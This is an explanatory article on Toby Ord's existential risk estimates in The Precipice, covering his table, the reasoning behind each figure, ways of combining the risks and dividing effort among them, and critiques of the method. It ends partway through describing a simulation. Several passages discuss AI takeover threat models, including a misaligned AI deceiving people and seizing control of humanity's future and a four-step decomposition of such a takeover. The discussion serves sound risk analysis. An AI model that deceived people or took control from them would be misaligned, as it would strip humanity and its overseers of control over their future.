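# Toby Ord's Table of Existential Risk Estimates in The Precipice

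## What does Table 6.1 say, and what do its numbers measure?

*The Precipice: Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity* (March 2020) is a book by Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford University, about the dangers that could destroy humanity's future. Ord had earlier worked on global health and poverty, and helped found effective altruism, a movement that uses reason and evidence to work out how to help others as much as possible. The "precipice" is his name for the present era, which began when nuclear weapons gave humanity the power to destroy itself. After earlier chapters discuss the dangers one at a time, Chapter 6, "The Risk Landscape", considers them together. *A critique of The Precipice*, an essay by four participants in a critique-writing challenge, quotes the chapter's aim to "contemplate the entire landscape of existential risk", including how the risks compare and combine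 and which to prioritize. Table 6.1 gives Ord's own odds for eleven sources of danger, along with his totals.

### Existential catastrophe, and what kind of probability

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", and an existential risk as a risk of such a catastrophe. Potential means the range of futures still open to humanity, and in particular how good the best realistic ones are. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *The Precipice* (2020), Ord described three ways of losing almost all of this potential: humanity could go extinct, civilisation could collapse and never recover, or the world could become locked into a dystopia, perhaps through a political or economic system that nobody can undo.

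Ord counts only extreme cases as collapse. In an interview that Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) published as *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he said he had in mind a world with no civilisation anywhere, as 15,000 years ago, where humanity was more likely to go extinct than to recover. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of the people in Europe, and in Ord's view it did not cause even a regional collapse. Existential catastrophe is defined to include more than extinction, although extinction is much easier to define. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the usual reason for the broader definition, which is that analysts who think through worst cases worry at least as much about outcomes that stop short of extinction but would be similarly bad.

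Ord writes that each probability is a credence, the degree of belief humanity should have in light of the best available evidence. The probabilities can't be measured frequencies, because an existential catastrophe can happen only once and there are no past cases to count. Even the asteroid estimate is a credence. Astronomers can calculate the chance that an asteroid more than ten kilometres across will hit the Earth, but they have no data on whether people would manage to deflect it or would survive the aftermath on stockpiled food.

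Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he gives the scientific figures where he discusses each risk, and that in the table he had tried to "cordon off my own subjective estimates". He did not expect the book's evidence to compel readers to adopt the same numbers. He printed them because a word like "serious" can describe a one-in-a-million danger, the kind that makes people put on a seat belt, or a far larger one. He thought it would be almost irresponsible to leave readers guessing which he meant.

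### The table

The rows below follow the table as reproduced in *The case for reducing existential risks*, an article by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation of which Ord was a trustee. All the figures are approximate, and the last column converts them to percentages. "Anthropogenic" risks arise from human activity.

| Source of the catastrophe | Ord's odds for the coming century | The same odds in percent |
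|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001 percent |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 percent |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001 percent |
| **Total natural risk** | **1 in 10,000** | **0.01 percent** |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 percent |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 percent |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 percent |
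| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 percent |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3 percent |
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 | 10 percent |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3 percent |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2 percent |
| **Total anthropogenic risk** | **1 in 6** | **17 percent** |
| **Total existential risk** | **1 in 6** | **17 percent** |

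The table's bottom two rows match because the natural risks are too small to change the rounded total. Supervolcanoes make up nearly all of the natural risk.

*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (Michael Aird, 2020) discusses in detail some labels in the table that need explaining. In "'Naturally' arising pandemics", the first word is in quotation marks because Ord does not class these pandemics as a natural risk. Air travel has changed how diseases spread, and medicine has changed how people fight them, so humanity's long survival is a weaker guide to the risk from pandemics than to the risk from volcanoes. "Other environmental damage" covers risks such as overpopulation, the exhaustion of critical resources and biodiversity loss. Aird was surprised that Ord's estimate for this category equals the one for nuclear war, but did not have much of an argument for a lower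 figure.

The "other anthropogenic" row covers dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes that a space mission might carry back from another planet, aliens, and the most radical scientific experiments. Splitting the 1 in 50 equally among these five would give each 1 in 250, four times Ord's figure for nuclear war. The split is presumably unequal, and Aird guessed that dystopia and nanotechnology account for most of it. The "unforeseen" row covers dangers that nobody has yet thought of. One reason to include them is that, as 80,000 Hours points out, people in 1900 who listed the greatest threats to civilisation would probably have left out nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and AI, since none of them existed. The two rows together come to about 1 in 19, so a good part of the total comes from dangers that Ord either treats briefly or cannot describe.

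### What counts as a catastrophe, and when

The table estimates the odds of existential catastrophe, which includes both extinction and other permanent losses of humanity's potential. Robert Wiblin described the figures as extinction odds when he introduced the table in his interview with Ord, and press reports have done so since. The difference matters a great deal for AI. "I'm not claiming that AI is an extinction risk," Ord told Wiblin and colleagues. He thought an AI that had gone badly wrong might not want to kill everyone, since humans could be the most interesting thing within its reach. It would use them for its own goals, and they would no longer decide their own future. Ord counts that as an existential catastrophe, even with billions of people alive. He uses the same definition in his later talk on how the risks have changed.

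The chance of extinction must therefore be lower than 1 in 6, but the table doesn't show how much lower. Some objections fail because they treat the estimates as chances of extinction alone. One commenter on Aird's essay thought the estimates were too high because a pandemic was unlikely to reach everyone in remote villages and submarines. Aird replied that it wouldn't have to, because if only those people survived, civilisation might never recover, or a lesser disaster might kill them.

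Ord dates a catastrophe to the point of no return, which can come long before the deaths, because he thinks attention should go to the time when somebody can still act. With an asteroid, that point is the last moment at which people could still have launched a deflection mission or begun to store enough food. With climate change, the gap could be centuries. If warming in the 2110s made a later collapse unavoidable, the catastrophe would fall within Ord's hundred years, although the collapse would come after them. A forecast of how many people will die by a certain year therefore doesn't measure the same thing as Ord's estimates. His hundred years run to about 2120, although he often says "this century" in conversation.

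Ord's figures allow for humanity's response to the risks. Forecasters often assume business as usual instead, meaning that people go on giving a danger about as much attention as they do now. Ord expects that as AI and biotechnology mature, near misses and plain evidence of their power will alert people to the danger, and that they will act. Without that response, his best guess for the total risk is about 1 in 3. He compares humanity's position to heading for a game of Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun. He thinks humanity will probably remove one before pulling the trigger, and could remove the other if it really tried.

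Ord had two reasons for printing the lower number, 1 in 6. A probability normally means a best guess at whether something will happen, with people's reactions included. Business as usual is also hard to define, because it could mean that spending on safety stays level or that it keeps growing on its present path. He conceded to Wiblin and colleagues that 1 in 3 might "in some sense" be the better headline, since it comes closer to what is at stake in the choice between ignoring the risks and dealing with them. A reader who lowers the 1 in 6 because they expect governments to act is counting the same response twice.

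### A factor of three

Ord cautions readers to treat the table's estimates "as representing the right order of magnitude" and says each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". That gives a range of 1 in 30 to 3 in 10 for unaligned AI and 1 in 90 to 1 in 10 for engineered pandemics. These ranges overlap, so the caveat alone puts their order in doubt. Nuclear war, however, would reach only about 1 in 330 even at three times Ord's figure, which is below the low end of the range for each of the four largest rows.

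Aird's reaction was "Only a factor of 3?!" Aird argued that a person could study these risks for a decade, write the book, and still reasonably be unsure how many zeros belong on the end of an estimate. Aird was all the more surprised because Ord had argued, in the book and in earlier papers, that people should allow for the chance that their whole model is wrong. The argument applies differently to different rows of the table. Asteroid researchers, for example, have real data and fairly well-established models. A figure as high as 1 in 10 could be a hundred times too high, but not a hundred times too low, since no probability exceeds one.

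A commenter, MichaelStJules, answered that when estimates are rounded to a power of ten, "the right order of magnitude" means "within a factor of about 3." On a logarithmic scale, the halfway point between 10^k and 10^(k+1) is 10^(k+1/2), or about 3.16 × 10^k, so an estimate that was off by more than that factor would have rounded to a different power of ten.

Aird more or less accepted the arithmetic but was still surprised, which seems right. The reply explains where the 3 comes from, but Aird doubted that anyone could know the order of magnitude. Rounding to powers of ten also doesn't explain every row, since Ord gives 1 in 30 twice and 1 in 50 once. On a logarithmic scale, 1 in 30 is almost exactly halfway between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, so rounding wouldn't settle which to use.

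A more charitable reading, which Aird also raised, is that "easily" means an error of a factor of 3 would not surprise Ord at all, while larger errors remain possible. Ord's comments in the interview support this reading. He told Wiblin and colleagues that a 2 percent estimate of the risk from AI would not be very different from his own 10 percent, because in such an uncertain area a little evidence can shift someone's estimate by a factor of five.

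Ord also said that his figure for AI is an average over a broad range of values that a much better-informed person might arrive at. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the well-informed answer is equally likely to be 19 percent or 1 percent. The right credence for now is 10 percent, but anyone who later learned the answer would move to nearly double that figure or to a tenth of it. A credence can therefore be the best one available and still be likely to change a great deal. A caveat about a factor of 3 doesn't make clear whether the current credence may be mistaken or may change as more is learned.

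### What the "unaligned AI" row covers

The largest number in the table is also the one with the least certain scope. Unaligned AI is, roughly, highly capable AI whose goals conflict with human values, but Aird could find no precise definition in the book, and no other row of the table deals with AI. Aird listed five things that the row might include:

- AI systems that do not even try to follow their operators' wishes, and may seize power
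- systems that do try, and make catastrophic mistakes
- systems that faithfully serve an operator who is malicious or hungry for power
- systems that pursue the values people think they hold, which turn out not to be the values they would hold on reflection
- systems with no aims of their own that do damage as a by-product, for instance by upsetting the balance between nuclear powers

Ord mostly discusses the first of these, an AI system seizing control, because he says he finds it the most plausible existential risk from AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this scenario famous in *Superintelligence*. Ord also mentions "other threats": a slow slide in which people hand over more and more power to AI systems, and the deliberate misuse of very powerful ones. He notes that the builders of a system may be trying to win wars or maximise profits, and may not be aiming at human values at all.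 He does not make clear whether the 1 in 10 estimate includes these cases.

If the AI row covers every route, then 1 in 10 is the whole existential risk from AI, and takeover by a rogue system accounts for only part of it. If the row covers takeover alone, the other routes need their own estimate. Their risk could be negligible, but it would have to be very small to be left out of a table that lists stellar explosion at 1 in a billion. If their risk is substantial, 1 in 10 is a minimum for AI, and either the rest is counted elsewhere, perhaps among the dystopias in the "other" row, or the total of 1 in 6 is also too low. Aird, who suspected that each of the first four routes contributes a good deal, saw this possibility as a reason to be more worried than a 1 in 10 risk would warrant.

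Ord's wording in the interview suggests a broad reading but doesn't settle the matter. He described the 10 percent as the chance that humanity creates something more intelligent than itself and then loses control of the future "in a negative way". A gradual handover fits that description as well as a sudden coup. Misuse fits less well, because if a dictator had an obedient AI, a human would still be in charge, though not humanity as a whole.

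Another researcher's estimate of a 5 percent risk of takeover by misaligned AI might therefore be half of Ord's estimate for that risk or equal to it, depending on how much of his 10 percent he assigns to other AI risks. The scope of his estimate also matters for deciding what to work on, because research on making AI systems follow their operators' intentions could in principle eliminate the risk from rogue systems but would do little about operators who intend harm.

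## How did Ord reach the numbers, and what does the chapter do with them?

The estimates in Ord's table rest on very different evidence. Humanity's long record of survival limits how high the natural risks can be. For AI and engineered pandemics, which have no such record, Ord relied on expert opinion, arguments about how the dangers might arise, and his own judgement. In the chapter, he then combines the estimates and considers where effort should go.

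### What 2,000 centuries of survival show

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk of extinction were 1 percent per century, the chance of lasting that long would be 0.99^2000, or about 2 in a billion, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. The argument covers all natural dangers together, including undiscovered ones.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, assumed a constant yearly extinction rate μ, which makes the probability of surviving t years e^(−μt). They then asked which rates would make humanity's survival so far implausibly lucky. At 1 in 14,000 per year, humanity would have had about one chance in a million of lasting 200,000 years. At 1 in 87,000, it would have had one chance in ten. If the record starts instead with the genus *Homo*, two million years ago,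 a one-in-ten chance of survival corresponds to a rate of 1 in 870,000 per year.

Per century, those limits are roughly 1 in 140, 1 in 870 and 1 in 8,700. Ord's total for natural risk, 1 in 10,000, is just below the lowest of them. Our own species' survival record is not enough to support a figure that low without the longer record of the genus Homo or evidence about particular hazards.

Supervolcanoes show how the two kinds of evidence fit together. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the chance of a supervolcanic eruption in the next century is about 1 in 200. At that rate, humanity has already lived through about ten such eruptions. His estimate of a 1 in 10,000 chance of existential catastrophe from a supervolcano implies that an eruption would have about a 1 in 50 chance of causing such a catastrophe.

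Only survivors can look back on a record of survival, so humanity's long record might be luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer that if extinction rates were very high, the few species that lasted long enough to do science would mostly have done so early and would have short records. In their simplest model, correcting for this bias loosens the limits on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two. Their answer fails if science always takes nearly 200,000 years to develop, because any species that developed it would then have a long record, however high the risk. They find that implausible because it leaves no room for chance. The timing of earlier advances varied, with some human communities in Africa making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before similar changes spread through Europe.

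The argument applies only to dangers that have stayed constant or shrunk. When the book came out, humanity had lived with nuclear weapons for 75 years and had never faced an AI more intelligent than itself. Surviving two thousand centuries without either is almost no evidence of how dangerous they are. As Ord pointed out to Wiblin and colleagues, this doesn't show that the new risks are high. It only means that our long survival can't reassure us about them as it does about asteroids.

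The record is also weaker evidence against permanent collapse than against extinction. Cities and writing go back about 50 centuries, from which Ord's method gives an upper limit on the risk of about 2 percent per century. Industrial society is so young that the same method gives a limit of 50 percent. Ord takes some comfort from civilisation having arisen independently more than five times, which suggests that survivors could rebuild it.

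### The dangers without a record

For nuclear war, Ord multiplies a 5 percent chance of a full-scale war by a 2 percent chance that such a war would end humanity's potential, which gives 1 in 1,000. He had expected a higher figure when he began the research. He changed his mind partly because the scientists now studying nuclear winter, the global cooling that would follow if soot blocked sunlight, do not suggest it would cause extinction. He also found it hard to see why civilisation would collapse in a place like New Zealand. His remaining worry is mostly about effects that nobody has modelled. Nuclear weapons had existed for 38 years before anyone proposed nuclear winter. His climate estimate rests on a similar worry, since he knows of no mechanism by which warming would plausibly destroy civilisation everywhere.

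The estimate for AI also has two steps. Ord thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity within the century. If they do, he thinks there is about a 20 percent chance that humanity does not survive and keep control of its future. Multiplying the two gives a risk of about 10 percent. Someone who felt certain that such AI was coming within the century, but agreed with Ord about the rest, would put the risk at about 20 percent.

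The 50 percent is better supported than the 20 percent. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the 50 percent matches surveys of AI experts and the public, as well as his own knowledge of the field. The 20 percent rests much more on his own judgement. He starts with an analogy to orangutans. Humans, unlike orangutans, control their future because of their intelligence and ability to work together, and a more intelligent AI could take that control away. Ord adds that the researchers trying to align AI with human values find the problem extremely difficult and are "not that hopeful". He would worry a lot less if advanced AI turned out to be a system that only answers questions and has no goals.

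Ord doubts the objection that 20 percent is too high because nobody would switch on a machine they knew to be that dangerous. Governments built nuclear arsenals that threatened everyone, including themselves, because they had strategic incentives to do so. The evidence about AI will probably also stay uncertain enough for developers to disagree about the risk, and those who think it is small will go ahead.

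Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times his figure for natural ones, mainly because a person can set out to design a disease that kills as many people as possible. Evolution selects natural pathogens for their ability to spread, and they kill their hosts only as far as that helps. He thinks laboratories that make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them contribute little of the risk, since the results stay fairly close to wild strains. State weapons programmes worry him more, but he guesses that small groups who want to kill everyone pose a larger risk over the whole century. Such groups have few resources now, but biological techniques spread quickly, and he says students could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR about a year after its invention.

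Very few people have ever tried to destroy humanity, but Ord argues that few had the means, so we can infer little from the historical record about a world in which a hundred times as many do. That is a good reason to put the risk well above 1 in 10,000, but it doesn't establish a figure of 1 in 30. Ord also did not publish everything he knew. When Wiblin asked how much he had held back about the worst possibilities, he replied, "Quite a lot." Describing them could help someone bring them about, but without those details, readers can't check what may be an important part of the case.

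Ord's estimate for unforeseen dangers has the least support of any in the table. He didn't put it much lower because people have failed to foresee dangers in the past. When asked why it wasn't higher, he conceded that he was less able to defend it against that objection.

### Where to start when evidence is thin

All of this depends on a person's prior, the probability they assign before seeing the evidence. In Bayesian reasoning, people revise their priors as evidence comes in, and with enough data, even those who started with very different priors reach similar probabilities. Existential catastrophe has no past cases to learn from, so estimates can't converge this way and the prior continues to matter.

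Ord starts from an overall impression of how likely something is and adjusts it. Many scientists would instead give any extraordinary claim a tiny starting probability and ask its supporters to prove it. If experts think there is an even chance of AI that surpasses humans, Ord sees no reason to begin by assuming that people would almost certainly stay in control afterwards. He told Wiblin and colleagues that a reasonable starting chance of losing control could lie anywhere between 5 and 95 percent. He thinks a sceptical prior may serve a social purpose in science, such as limiting false discoveries, but says "You should take a realistic stance on everything."

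An invented example shows how much the starting estimate matters. Suppose a piece of evidence is ten times as likely to appear if a danger is real as if it is not. Seeing it would move a person who started at 1 in a million to about 1 in 100,000, which is still low enough to ignore, and a person who started at 1 in 5 to about 71 percent.

Arden Koehler, who interviewed Ord with Wiblin, objected that his approach could make everything frightening, especially the least understood things. Ord agreed that ignorance alone is not enough. He said he would be far less concerned about AI without the analogy with human intelligence and the arguments that a system pursuing a goal would have reasons to deceive people and take control. So he gives a danger a substantial starting probability only when there is some positive argument for it. How strong that argument has to be is a matter of judgement, and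 people who judge it differently will reach very different estimates.

### From the rows to the total

Adding the separate rows gives about 19 percent. That is too high if the risks are independent, because it counts a future containing two catastrophes twice. The correct method for independent risks is to multiply the chances of escaping each one and subtract the result from 1:

1 − (0.9 × 0.967 × 0.967 × 0.98 × …) ≈ 17.8 percent

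That is 1 in 5.6, which rounds to Ord's 1 in 6, or 16.7 percent. The calculation is a check that the published figures are consistent, not Ord's own derivation of the total.

The risks are probably not independent. If governments cooperated closely over the next hundred years, they would probably handle both AI and biotechnology more safely, and if they became bitter rivals, both would be more dangerous. Catastrophes would then tend to cluster in the same possible futures, which lowers the total for any given set of individual estimates. The total would be 10 percent if every future with one of the smaller catastrophes also had an AI catastrophe, and 19 percent if no future had more than one catastrophe.

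Overlap also affects how much removing one risk lowers the total. If the overlap were complete, eliminating engineered pandemics would leave the total at 10 percent, because AI would still cause a catastrophe in every future where a pandemic would have. Large risks matter more than their share of the table suggests, especially when risks are positively correlated.

The effect exists even when risks are independent. If humanity faces one risk of 10 percent and another of 90 percent, its chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 percent, so the total risk is 91 percent. Removing the 10 percent risk lowers the total by only one percentage point, to 90 percent, because the larger risk would probably destroy humanity anyway. Removing the 90 percent risk lowers the total by 81 points, to 10 percent, although that risk is only nine times as large.

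Most people don't reason this way. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked participants to divide an imaginary $100 million among projects against three independent risks. The 783 people in the first experiment spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive.

At the levels in Ord's table, however, the effect is small. If the risks are independent, removing AI risk lowers the total by about 9.1 percentage points, and removing engineered pandemics lowers it by about 2.8. Ord's estimate for AI is three times his estimate for engineered pandemics, and removing it lowers the total by about 3.2 times as much.

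### Risk factors and security factors

Ord's table has no row for great-power war, but he thinks it matters more than most of the dangers listed. He calls it an existential risk factor, meaning something that raises existential risk without itself being the catastrophe. He measures a risk factor by how much the total risk would fall if it disappeared. He told Wiblin and colleagues that removing any chance of great-power war this century would eliminate something like a tenth of all existential risk, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. A tenth of his total of 1 in 6 is 1 in 60, or about 1.7 percentage points. That is more than 100 times the total natural risk, so someone working on relations between the United States and China could be doing more for humanity's survival than someone tracking asteroids.

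Risk factors divide the same total risk differently, so their sizes can't simply be added to the table's rows or to one another. Much of the harm from great-power war, for example, would come through AI and engineered pandemics, which the table already counts. Ord roughly guesses that climate change contributes between 0.1 and 1 percentage point as a risk factor, possibly more than its direct risk of 0.1 points, because it strains governments and international relations.

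A security factor lowers existential risk. Ord suggested that better education might be one. He also called the whole idea "a dangerous observation", because nearly any good cause has some connection to humanity's survival. People could use it to justify work they already wanted to do, and neglect narrower problems where they would achieve more.

### Dividing effort among the risks

Ord compares priorities by importance, tractability and neglectedness, a method common in effective altruism. Importance is the value of solving a problem, tractability is how much of it a given percentage increase in resources would solve, and neglectedness is how few resources it already gets. The table covers only importance. Ord says that even perfect estimates would not show how tractable or neglected the risks are.

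Ord proposes a principle of proportionality for turning the table into a budget. If the risks are equally tractable, or if nobody knows which are more tractable, the world should divide its resources among them according to each one's share of the total risk. If the total is the simple sum of the rows, AI would get about 53 percent, engineered pandemics 18 percent and nuclear war about half of 1 percent. These shares are a target for the whole world, so a single donor should look at what others already spend and help move the overall division towards them.

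In 2022, the four critics from the critique-writing challenge objected that Ord does not justify the principle and only credits it in an endnote to Owen Cotton-Barratt, another Oxford researcher. In what they believed was the original article, they found it stated as a conjecture without a proof. They also complained that Ord spends much of the book on the size of the risks and hardly any of it on tractability. They argued that tractability could differ greatly between risks, because scientists understand biological risks fairly well and much of the remaining work is engineering and policy, whereas nobody has a precise account of how an AI catastrophe would unfold.

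The missing proof is the easier problem to fix. Cotton-Barratt says in *Areas of endeavour* that the expected returns from working on a problem of unknown difficulty should often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources, so each doubling of resources yields roughly the same progress. Suppose spending x on a risk of size r removes a fraction k × log(x) of it, with the same k for every risk. The next dollar spent on that risk then does good in proportion to r/x. The best budget makes r/x equal across all the risks, since otherwise moving a dollar from one risk to another would help. Spending is then proportional to risk. The principle therefore follows from logarithmic returns and equal tractability, at least for risks small enough that their reductions roughly add up.

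Ord says little about tractability, but he told Wiblin and colleagues that halving a risk is probably about equally hard whatever its size, unless the risk is so close to certain that the disaster has many separate causes. If he is right, the same effort reduces large risks by more percentage points than small ones. Halving the AI risk would remove 5 percentage points, compared with 0.05 for the nuclear risk.

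That is a sensible default for someone who knows nothing else, but the results are sensitive to it. Elga and colleagues show that, when every dollar spent on a risk buys the same improvement, the best division depends on the chance of surviving each risk divided by how much a given sum would raise that chance. In Ord's table the chance of surviving each risk is between 90 and 100 percent, so nearly all the variation comes from what the money can achieve. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a forum essay, allows for large differences in tractability even under logarithmic returns. Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is only three times his estimate for engineered pandemics, so the two would deserve equal shares if work on pandemics were three times as tractable. Work on nuclear war would have to be a hundred times as tractable as work on AI to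 deserve an equal share, so Ord's default is a much safer guide to that comparison.

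## Is the method sound, and are the numbers too high?

### Numbers that nobody can check

Nobody will be able to check Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 against what happens. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods*, a book chapter on quantifying existential risk, quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that experiments can't verify apocalyptic predictions, "at least not more than once". After an existential catastrophe, there may be nobody left to check the estimate, and if humanity reaches 2120 with its potential intact, that outcome will fit a risk of 1 in 6 almost as well as a risk of 1 in 6,000.

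In *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023), the data scientist Steven Stern called 1 in 6 "quite a specific number" and asked what it could mean. Forecasts are calibrated if their probabilities match how often the events happen, so that it rains about one time in six when the forecast gives a 1 in 6 chance. Forecasts discriminate if they rank likelier outcomes above less likely ones, even if the probabilities are wrong. Stern sees no basis for thinking that Ord's values are calibrated, and suggests reading the table as a ranking. This doesn't help much, because testing a ranking also requires outcomes, and Stern would rank AI far lower than Ord does.

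The four critics from the critique-writing challenge objected to Ord's reliance on expert judgement. They cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that specialists often predict political and economic events less well than simple rules do. Some people forecast much better, but the critics found no sign in the book that Ord had relied on them, and no evidence that forecasting works more than about five years ahead. They suggested investing first in resilience, such as food, water and medicine for the survivors of any disaster. Prioritising resilience also requires judging probabilities, since stored food would help after a nuclear war but do little against an AI that had taken control.

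The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past cases, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to an AI catastrophe has happened. The second is to calculate from a theory, as asteroid researchers do when they extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the rare large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and governance. The third is personal judgement, which a forecaster can support only with a good record on other questions.

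Even a good forecasting record is weak evidence that someone can estimate the probability of rare events. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and a second does the same but never goes below 1 percent. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

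Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using such numbers to justify restricting AI development, though not to forecasting as research. They argue that a state that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and they favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They do see a role in policy for forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, since a good record on those is evidence of skill at predicting more of them. A reader replied that their own claim that restrictions would probably increase existential risk is also an uncertain forecast.

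Ord replies that leaving out the numbers doesn't remove the judgement, and only hides disagreement behind words like "serious". In an endnote to *The Precipice*, he writes that some people avoid numbers because they don't want to be pinned down, but that he would "love to be pinned down". He also argues that a good deal of imprecision makes no practical difference, since AI would still be a key global priority if the risk were 1 in 100.

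That is a good reply to someone who would put the risk at 1 in 100, but some critics' estimates are far lower. The objection does show that the table shouldn't be treated as a measurement, or as sufficient grounds for a costly law. It doesn't show that the numbers are too high, because a probability that nobody can check could be wrong in either direction.

### The case for the AI estimate

Ord splits his AI estimate into only two steps, and most of the dispute is about the second, a 20 percent chance of losing control. In 2020 a critic of the book divided the path to catastrophe into four steps and estimated the risk at 1 in 2,000, which is 200 times lower than Ord's figure. A researcher who replied put different numbers on the same steps. Each percentage is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

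| Step | Critic | Researcher who replied |
|---|---|---|
| People develop AI that outperforms them at nearly everything | 50 percent | 80 percent |
| It gains enough power to take over | 10 percent | 5 percent |
| It has a reason to take over | 10 percent | 30 percent |
| It causes extinction or keeps control permanently | 10 percent | 99 percent |
| **All four** | **0.05 percent** | **1.2 percent** |

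The critic argued that power depends on much more than intelligence. Hitler and Stalin rose by winning people's loyalty and capturing existing institutions, though they were not the greatest minds of their generation. An AI without a body might find that hard. The critic also thought Ord had assumed a system that maximises a reward, when people often settle for what is good enough. The critic added that an AI in power might later change its goals.

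The researcher answered that an AI can deal with people through a screen, as people did during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that an AI hostile enough to subjugate humanity would be very unlikely to relent. The researcher also thought the four steps described the wrong scenario, because they required a single system to take over. For many AI systems acting together, the researcher gave a higher estimate of about 8 percent, close to Ord's.

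The critic's method makes it easy to see where people disagree, but multiplying steps can produce numbers that are far too low. The blogger titotal gives an example in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. In 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming he had a 50 percent chance of surviving each of several stages. But a candidate strong enough to survive the early stages was also likely to survive the later ones. Similarly, an AI able to seize power from humanity would probably be good at keeping it, which makes the critic's 10 percent for the last step hard to defend.

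The critic's doubts about the technology have held up poorly. They rested on the limits of deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data. In 2020, deep learning seemed to need clear measures of success, such as the score in an Atari game. The researcher predicted that this would change within five years, and in March 2023 cited ChatGPT as evidence that it had. This progress is also a reason to think Ord's own figure is too low. Multiplying the researcher's 80 percent for the first step by Ord's 20 percent for losing control gives a risk of 16 percent.

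### Engineered pandemics and the catch-all rows

For engineered pandemics, the 2020 critic listed five conditions and gave each a probability. A pathogen capable of causing extinction must be biologically possible (1 percent), people must become able to make it within the century (10 percent), and someone must make and release it (20 percent). Public health measures must then fail in every major country (10 percent), and tests, treatments and vaccines must come too late (10 percent). Multiplying these probabilities gives 2 in a million, more than 16,000 times lower than Ord's 1 in 30.

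Part of that gap exists because the two are estimating different things. The critic estimates the chance of extinction and assumes that about 7,000 survivors could prevent it, so the pathogen would have to kill more than 99.9999 percent of people. Ord also counts a collapse from which the survivors never recover. The last two percentages also look low, because anyone trying to kill everybody would look for a pathogen that defeats quarantines and vaccines. If, for illustration, the first condition had a 10 percent chance and the last two had 50 percent each, the result would be 1 in 2,000, which is 250 times the critic's figure but still far below Ord's.

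In *Exaggerating the risks*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) examines whether any of the book's evidence supports Ord's estimate of 1 in 30. Ord describes experiments that made a flu virus transmissible between ferrets, and accidents in which pathogens escaped from laboratories. Thorstad replies that the US government commissioned a thousand-page report on such research, and the worst case it modelled was 80 million deaths. Ord also describes the Soviet weapons programme, with its 9,000 scientists and tons of smallpox, but he leaves out a leading bioweapons expert's conclusion that the programme never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle.

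Ord's remaining argument concerns the spread of biotechnology to small groups. His main example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked people with nerve gas and tried to make an anthrax weapon. Thorstad disputes that the cult wanted to destroy humanity, and adds that even if it did, this wouldn't show that such a group could ever acquire the means. Ord also asks what will happen when people like this can create a global pandemic, but Thorstad objects that asking this question doesn't amount to an argument.

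A commenter replied that Thorstad's evidence concerns the wrong period. Amateur biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than it was in 2023, and no study can yet provide evidence about it. Another commenter pointed out that vaccines and protective equipment will improve too, and still found Ord's figure ad hoc. Thorstad shows that a reader can't derive 1 in 30 from the book's evidence. Ord never said that a reader could, and he deliberately left out some of what he knew. Readers therefore have to take much of this estimate on trust, but Thorstad's criticisms don't establish how much lower it should be.

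The "unforeseen" and "other" rows have even less support. Wiblin suggested that the "unforeseen" estimate could be lower because the AI, pandemic and nuclear rows already cover computing, the life sciences and physics, leaving no obvious major source of danger. The "unforeseen" and "other" rows matter more if the other estimates are lowered. If the critic's figures replaced Ord's for AI and engineered pandemics, and the risks were independent, the total would fall only to about 5.6 percent, or 1 in 18, and nearly all of that would come from these two rows.

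### The optimizer's curse

Some critics think that ranking threats inflates the numbers at the top of the list. Suppose the true risk is 0.25 percent for threat A and 1 percent for threat B. An evaluator who gets B about right but overestimates A eightfold, at 2 percent, will put A first. The top-ranked threat therefore tends to be one that the evaluator has overestimated, an effect called the optimizer's curse.

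A simulation from June 2026 shows how large the effect could be:

1. The computer creates 100 threats. Their true probabilities follow a power law with a minimum of 1 in 10 million, so threats above any given level of risk are ten times rarer than threats above a tenth of that level. Only about one threat in 100,000 has a true risk above 1 percent.
2. It multiplies each true probability by a random error, 10^N, where N comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. About 68 percent of the estimates fall within a factor of 100 of the truth, and overestimates are as common as underestimates.
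3. It picks the threat with the highest estimate.
4. It repeats the process several thousand times and compares the winners' estimates with their true risks.

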